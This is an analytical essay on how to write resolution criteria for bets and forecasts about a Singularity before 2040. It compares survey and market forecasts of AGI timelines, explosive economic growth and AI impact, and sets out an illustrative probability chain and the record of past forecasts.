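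The sceptic said that $50,000 was a large part of his savings and that he would bet at most $10,000, which the other man thought might be too little to bother with. He also expected shares to return about 10% a year, which would have raised the repayment to about $101,000. The two hardly differed on the milestone they were negotiating over, because the sceptic agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031 and doubted only that explosive growth would follow.

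The man who made the offer wasn't sure, with reason, that drafting the terms was worth the time. Someone who makes an even-money bet of $10,000 and gives himself a 60% chance of winning expects to gain $2,000. If his time is worth $100 an hour, twenty hours of drafting cancel that gain. But other people can reuse good terms for free, so a forecasting site or a foundation may have more reason to pay for the drafting than either bettor does.

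### Debts, statistics and arbiters

The August bet is "an honor commitment backed by reputation", according to the agreement, and nobody has set aside the $300,000 at stake. Ho could owe $200,000 in 2033, and Albanie and Cohen would have no security if he were bankrupt by then. Escrow would protect them, but it would be expensive. If the sceptics locked up $240,000 for seven years in an account that paid no interest, and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, they would give up about $98,000 in interest to win $60,000. An escrow account that held index funds would avoid most of this cost.

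A bet also depends on its statistics remaining available and reliable. Yudkowsky and Caplan allowed for the possibility that the consumer price index would be retired, modified or "totally bogus under the Trump administration", in which case they would agree on another index or ask a third party. Naming the replacement in advance would be safer, because once the figures are in, each side will prefer the index that lets it win.

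The same reasoning applies to arbiters. The August bettors plan to choose theirs later, possibly after a dispute has begun, when the side ahead on the official figures would have an incentive to reject every candidate. But naming an arbiter early is also risky. Jones would have looked like an excellent neutral arbiter in 2025, but he now works for Anthropic.

A panel is more robust than a single arbiter. Suppose each arbiter has an 80% chance of still being alive, willing and independent at the end of 2039. A panel of three then has a 90% chance of keeping at least two members, and a panel of five has a 94% chance of keeping at least three. These figures assume that losing one arbiter doesn't change the chance of losing another. But a Singularity could easily remove all of them together by killing them, making them rich from AI shares, or leaving them reliant on advice from the machines they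 are supposed to judge.

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges it plausible that, in at least one year up to the end of 2044, world output was at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

Letting Caplan judge his own bet is defensible. He has to judge what output "conceptually" was, so he can correct for faults in the official statistics. Karnofsky was thinking of AI systems that build enormous amounts in outer space for reasons of their own, which no statistical office would count. A fair-minded person could handle that case better than any formula written today. Caplan also has a public betting record to protect, and $5,000 is a small reward for ruining it, though the same arrangement would be reckless with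 $5 million at stake. He has named three substitutes, in order. If either man dies, nobody owes anything, but a substitute will still declare whose forecast was right.

A Metaculus question defines superintelligence as an AI that can do anything people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, or can learn to within a week. This includes top-level sport, for which the AI may design robots. The question resolves "according to widespread media and historical consensus". This avoids relying on a particular person or organization that might go bankrupt or take a job at Anthropic, but a consensus can take a very long time to form, and somebody at Metaculus still has to decide whether it has formed. When Musk and Altman declared in July that the Singularity had begun, the media reported it widely but reached no consensus.

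Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accuses prediction markets and Metaculus of constantly "gaming resolution criteria". A forecaster who has studied a question's exact wording can beat one who has studied the subject itself, and the published probability then reflects the wording rather than the likelihood of the event.

### Four designs for a question about 2040

A single public question on whether the Singularity will come before 2040 could use one measurement, as the August bettors did. That makes disputes rare, but the measurement may not track what people care about. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell accepts that higher GDP usually goes with better lives, both between countries and between earlier and later decades. He argues that the same doesn't follow for two possible futures with different technologies. If someone in 2046 could tell us which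 of the two had happened, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. A question about growth alone would then have a clear answer that told us little about how far life had changed.

A question could instead combine several tests and require most of them to be met. Suppose there are four tests with independent errors, and each has a 10% chance of being met if there is no Singularity and a 70% chance if there is one.

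| Tests that must be met | Chance of a false positive | Chance of detecting a real Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 34% | 99% |
| At least two | 5% | 92% |
| At least three | 0.4% | 65% |
| All four | 0.01% | 24% |

Requiring two of the four tests looks like an excellent rule. deBoer's list resembles the top row, since a single broken limit is enough, but it has seventeen tests instead of four.

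But the calculation treats the four tests as imperfect measures of the same thing, when tests of machine intelligence, AI research, growth and earnings measure different things. Settling the question by counting how many tests are met therefore relies on a compromise definition of the Singularity that hardly anyone holds.

A panel of judges could consider evidence that nobody thought of in 2026, but forecasters would then be predicting the judges' decision. Musk and LeCun would probably reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, so the result might depend more on who chose the panel than on what happened. Judges are much more useful when they answer a narrow factual question, such as whether a machine did an accountant's job as well as an accountant.

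The remaining choice is to ask separate questions and never declare an overall verdict. One question could cover 15% growth, another an AI that beats the best specialists, and another the labour share. Forecasters who disagree about what the Singularity is could still agree about what they expect, and readers could pick the question closest to their own definition. This is the best design for forecasting, but it won't satisfy people who want to know whether the Singularity will happen. It also won't help two people settle a single bet, because they need a rule that gives a yes or no answer.

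### A sample criterion

For those two people, a reasonable first draft might combine a test of growth with a test of what machines can do:

> The Singularity occurred before 2040 if some year from 2027 to 2039 met two conditions. First, world output per person, after inflation, was at least 15% higher than in any earlier year. Second, by the end of that year, AI and robots on open sale could do at least half of the paid work that people did in 2026, equally well and for less than a tenth of what it cost then.

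The growth condition requires a large effect on the world, and the work condition rules out booms with other causes. The International Monetary Fund's figures of October 2041 would decide whether the growth condition was met. A panel of five would test the work condition by running blind trials on a sample of jobs. Someone acting in bad faith could easily exploit loopholes in this draft.

Suppose a pandemic in 2038 kills a fifth of humanity and leaves the machines intact. If total output falls by 5%, output per person rises by 19%. If AI can already do half of all work by then, a test based on output per person would require the arbiter to declare a Singularity even though total output fell. Using total output instead avoids this problem and removes the need for a rule about who counts as human. Population growth also raises total output, but too slowly to create a false positive.

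The draft could also miss steady growth. If world output grew 14% a year from 2027 to 2039, it would end up 5.5 times as large, yet the arbiter would have to rule that no Singularity had occurred. The draft could borrow Karnofsky's multiple and also accept any year in which output was at least four times its 2026 level. Reaching that level by 2039 would take average growth of about 11% a year. Steady growth of 10% would still fail the test, but that would be a less serious omission.

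The phrase "half of the paid work" is also ambiguous. If it means half of all hours, the sample will include hundreds of millions of farm labourers in poor countries. A robot that replaced someone earning $3 a day would have to cost less than 30 cents a day, and the condition might fail even if AI had taken over every office in the world. Weighting jobs by pay would make office work count for much more. "On open sale" causes trouble as well, because a government might keep the best systems for its own use. With these repairs, the criterion reads:

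> The Singularity occurred before 2040 if some year from 2027 to 2039 met two conditions. First, total world output that year, after inflation, was at least 15% above its level in any earlier year or at least four times its 2026 level. Second, by the end of that year, AI and robots in use anywhere could do at least half of the work that people were paid for in 2026, with each job weighted by its pay, equally well and for less than a tenth of its 2026 cost.

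Better drafting can't answer some objections to a test based on economic growth. The question would resolve no if a superintelligence appeared in the autumn of 2039, because the growth figures wouldn't show it before the deadline. It would also resolve no if one appeared in 2030 but the economy never grew by more than 6% a year. Anyone who shares Vinge's definition would then say the criterion is wrong, and would do better to bet on a different one.

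Someone must also be alive to apply the criterion. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a transformation that people survive, a 10% chance to AI killing everyone before 2040, and a 70% chance to neither. Her best answer is 20/90, or about 22%, if the question is void when nobody can settle it, and 20% if it counts as no. If she considers both of the first two outcomes a Singularity, she thinks the chance of one is 30%, so her correct answer under either rule is lower than her actual estimate.

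## What forecasts for 2040 say under each test

Forecasters on Metaculus think a machine will almost certainly pass the site's parity exam before 2040. Economists expect the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, much as it does now. Both groups could be right, because a machine could pass the exam without changing the growth rate.

Most of the current figures come from a few surveys. Metaculus supplies the parity forecast, from a question by Anthony, and two dates for general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish in leading venues. It ran its latest round in December 2024 but published the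 results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a much smaller survey by the publication Cybernews. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI experts and superforecasters about economic growth in the United States in 2030 and 2050.

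| Test | What has to happen | Who made the forecast, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | A machine outscores two of three graduate students | Metaculus, about 2,800 forecasters, November 2025 | 96% before 2040 |
| Machine intelligence | One system completes the "weakly general" checklist | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Machine intelligence | One system completes the "first general" checklist | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
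| Machine intelligence | AI on sale outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel agrees that it does | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median date 2050 |
| Machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
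| Machine intelligence | Machines can do every occupation | The same survey | 50% by 2098 |
| AI that speeds up AI | AI helps to build a better version of itself, which continues the process with little human help | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 26% say it exists already; 21% expect it within two years |
| Overall effect on society | AI matters at least as much as agriculture did | Experts on the same panel, April–May 2026 | 35% by 2040 |
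| Growth | Average American growth, 2045–49 | Economists, October 2025–February 2026 | 2.5% a year |
| Relative earnings | Unaugmented people earn under 1% of what augmented people earn | Apparently nobody | – |

The Cybernews figures are shares of people, so they don't translate into a probability. They also don't give a clear share for 2040, because another 35% of the researchers expected self-improving AI in three to 25 years, or between 2029 and 2051. The share who expected it before 2040 could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 83%.

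### A median of 2050 is not an even chance by 2050

People often quote the panel's 2050 as the year by which AGI will probably exist. But the experts gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median probability for that was 80%. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

They also gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 on the same assumption. That makes the chance of AGI before 2040 about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%.

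The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so if it rises steadily in between, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 was also only about 40%. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the same result as multiplying each expert's two numbers and taking the median.

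The question also asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and experts may disagree for years after a system first qualifies. In the Cybernews survey, 22% of the researchers said AGI already existed. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an early report because of an error involving this kind of question, where panelists predict what the panel will say rather than the event itself.

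The panel's definition also allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces, so AGI's arrival might hardly affect growth until the price came down.

### How much of the spread comes from the wording

Passing a two-hour exam is much easier than outperforming nearly all professionals in every office job. This difference probably explains most of the gap between Metaculus's 96% and the panel's 20%, although the forecasters also differ. The dates forecast for Metaculus's two checklists are four years apart, even though both forecasts come from users of the same site.

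The dates from the AI Impacts survey are harder to explain. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers differ so much, though it thinks definitions and phrasing contribute.

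The 56-year gap therefore can't be the time the researchers expect between two events. A better explanation is that they have no settled forecast, and that "every occupation" makes them think of nurses, judges and plumbers while "every task" doesn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, so 2042 should be cited together with 2098.

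A stricter definition doesn't always produce a later date. The AI Impacts definition covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's definition is easier to meet, because it leaves out physical work and lets machines cost up to five times as much as people. Yet the panel's date for a 50% chance is about 2057, fifteen years later than the AI Impacts date.

Some of this may be due to who responds. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got a reply rate of about 10%. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where the survey finds people to invite. The review mentions a possible bias in the other direction, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

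A question's wording can move the median date by decades, but experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In a 2025 survey that the review cites, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. That gap reflects different beliefs about AI rather than different definitions.

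### How large the effect will be by 2040

One of the panel's questions is close to being about a transformation of human affairs. It uses the "Technological Richter Scale", which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is for those of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch).

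On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures: 34%, 23% and 8.5%. If a Singularity has to matter at least as much as farming, which means level 9 or 10, the experts' forecasts imply about a 35% chance of one before 2040 and the superforecasters' about 32%.

Both groups raised their estimates over the previous nine months. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed their estimates little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

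The advantage of this question over the others is that it asks directly about what most people care about. But the answer isn't based on a measurement, so two historians could agree on everything that happened by 2040 and still put AI on different levels. The scale ranks the size of an effect and ignores its speed. That matters less here because farming took thousands of years to spread, so an equally large effect by 2040 would be abrupt by any ordinary standard.

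The experts' 35% for level 9 or above is higher than their 20% for AGI before 2040. Some of them may think AI could rival agriculture while still failing the panel's definition of AGI, for example by transforming science but remaining poor at running a school. The 35% may also be higher because it comes from averages, which a few very confident experts can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians.

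### Forecasts of growth

No group in the study by Karger and colleagues expected explosive growth. The median forecast for annual growth in 2045–49 was 2.5% among economists and superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

The respondents also considered a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, writes prize-worthy books and completes years of research in days or months. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. Even if it happens, they expect only modest acceleration:

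| Forecast for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 5.3% | 9.3% |

The usual threshold of 15% is well above all of these figures. But the study didn't ask for the chance of a single year above 15%, and we can't calculate it from the results. Three percentiles reveal very little about extreme outcomes, and the normal (bell-shaped) curve that the paper fits to each person's growth forecasts makes such outcomes almost impossible by assumption. For these reasons, it would be a mistake to trust the probability of about 1 in 80,000 that a normal curve through the economists' median and 90th percentile in the table gives for average growth of 15% or more. In August the sceptics in the growth bet offered odds that imply a 20% chance of a single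 year above 15% by the end of 2033, if a dollar is worth the same whether or not that happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises the economists' reasons, which are mostly about delay: electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and populations are ageing. The respondents who expected the fastest growth tended to stress scientific breakthroughs. Some said American GDP might no longer be relevant in such a world, or that it was unclear whether an expansion into space would count.

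Fewer than 150 of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. By comparison, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 44 minutes for each of the institute's regular surveys. The eight-hour survey's website displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept the answers too close to those rates.

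### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Karger and colleagues found that nearly all of the disagreement between economists about growth was about what capable AI would do to the economy. They were testing the economist Cunningham's 2025 argument that people might disagree about growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. They divided the variance of the economists' forecasts for growth in 2045–49 into parts. About 80% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 19% from disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

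The result is less decisive for 2040 than it looks, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists might both expect moderate progress by then, but one might expect AGI in 2035 while the other thinks it will never arrive. Their growth forecasts for 2050 could differ greatly, and the study would count all of that difference as disagreement about economic effects. Its figures for 2030 avoid this problem, and they also show disagreement about effects explaining more of the variance (16%) than disagreement about capabilities (0.3%). Those figures are good evidence against Cunningham's view for the near term.

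Views on self-improving AI also seem to vary with where researchers work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible but not on when it might happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. This may be because the staff know more about the newest systems or because optimists are more likely to join laboratories, but we can't tell which from 25 interviews.

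### The missing forecast of earnings

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of the earnings ratio between augmented and unaugmented people. Making one would be hard, because the forecaster would first have to predict who will be augmented.

The labour share is the nearest substitute with published forecasts. Karger and colleagues report that it was 55.5% in 2025. Economists expect it to be 50% in 2050. In the rapid scenario, they expect 45% and AI experts expect 40%. These are large falls, but workers would still receive a substantial part of national income. The economists also expect the median American household to earn about $93,000 in 2050, or $100,000 in the rapid scenario, compared with $81,000 in 2023, after inflation.

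The earnings ratio could still be very low, because the pay of a small augmented group would hardly affect these figures. But the forecasts are evidence against the collapse in ordinary pay that Chace's "economic singularity" would require.

### "AI 2040" as a recommendation

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and ends in disaster. The group calls its next scenario, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the title looks like a later forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

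Whether the delayed world counts as a Singularity before 2040 depends on the test. Superintelligence arrives just too late to meet the deadline. But *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth as "roughly doubling every year" under the plan, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. If that means output doubles each year, the delayed world passes every growth test. If it means the growth rate doubles each year, growth would rise from 3.5% to 28% in three years and still pass the 15% test. Karger's economists, by contrast, expect 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even after rapid progress in AI.

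The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that three of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, pushed their expected dates for AGI progressively later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says its timelines have since become slightly shorter. It forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone tests AI's role in research and does not directly measure growth.

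*AI 2040* also shows why a forecast for 2040 depends partly on politics. Someone who thinks superintelligence is technically possible by 2030 might still give it only a modest chance of arriving before 2040 if she expects governments to agree on a delay and enforce it.

### An illustrative chain

The tests can be put in order, with a probability for each step given the ones before. The following numbers are made up for illustration:

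- 90% that AI reaches broad human-level capability before 2040;
- 50% that AI then accelerates its own development, also before 2040;
- 40% that explosive growth follows before the deadline, if both of those happen.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18%. A person with these beliefs gives the Singularity a 90% chance if it means capable machines, 45% if it means self-accelerating AI and 18% if it means explosive growth by this route. A reporter could quote any of these figures as that person's forecast for "the Singularity before 2040".

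| Change to one link | Chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Capability becomes certain | 20% |
| Self-acceleration becomes certain | 36% |
| Growth becomes certain once the other two happen | 45% |
| Growth falls to 5% | 2% |

The result depends most on the last link. Raising its probability by ten percentage points adds 4.5 points to the result, compared with 3.6 for self-acceleration and 2 for capability. Informed people also disagree most about this link. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that explosive growth by 2100 has a roughly 50% chance if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. The economists in the study evidently think it much less likely.

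There is little evidence for the middle link. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median researcher gave an argument for an intelligence explosion "about even" odds of being broadly correct. This matches the 50% above, but the same researchers gave only a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of matching them, which is far too long a period for a forecast about 2040. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) used a more useful method, collecting predictions for several hypothetical situations, but its pilot survey included only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters.

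Every link also has to use the same definition of capability. Using the panel's 20% for AGI in the first link and leaving the others unchanged lowers the answer to 4%. But a system that outperforms nearly all professionals should be much more likely to speed up research and growth than one that passes an exam, so someone who adopts the stricter definition should also raise the probabilities of the later links. Raising them to 80% and 70%, for example, would bring the answer to 11%.

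The chain also leaves out other routes to explosive growth. For example, machines could replace workers quickly enough to cause it even if AI never accelerates its own development. If the chance of that is 5% when capability arrives but self-acceleration doesn't, it adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about two percentage points, to the 18%.

### The record of earlier forecasts

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The most common prediction put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, as were then-current predictions to those that had already failed.

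The latest AI Impacts result fits the pattern, since 2042 was 18 years away when the researchers answered. But people who always think AI is twenty years away would have pushed their date back by eight years between 2016 and 2024. The survey's median moved the other way:

| Survey round | Even chance that machines can do every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
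| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Some of this shift could come from changes in who replied. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* raises this problem with group forecasts in general and tracks individuals' forecasts instead. Still, a fall from 45 years to 18 in eight years is too large to dismiss easily, and the researchers gave their latest answers before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026.

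Forecasts with nearer deadlines are better evidence of forecasters' skill, and recent ones about AI capability have tended to be too cautious. In April and May 2026, the institute's panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

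The experts also gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. That would take less than six months at the recent pace of roughly four months per doubling, and less than ten at the older pace of seven months. The superforecasters were closer, but both groups seem to have expected a sharp slowdown that had not yet begun.

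An Anthropic researcher says he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in November. If mathematicians accept the proof and credit AI with it, AI will have solved one of these problems more than thirteen years before the 2040 deadline. Experts who gave this a 30% chance would get a Brier score of 0.49, and those who gave it 81% would get 0.04. One result can't show that 30% was an unreasonable estimate, but it would support the group that expected faster progress.

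Economists' growth forecasts have not yet proved too low, as forecasts of AI capability have. This record is therefore a reason to raise estimates of what machines will be able to do by 2040, but a much weaker reason to raise estimates of their effect on output. In the illustrative chain, the capability step already has a probability of 90%, so raising it to 100% would add only two percentage points to the chance of explosive growth.
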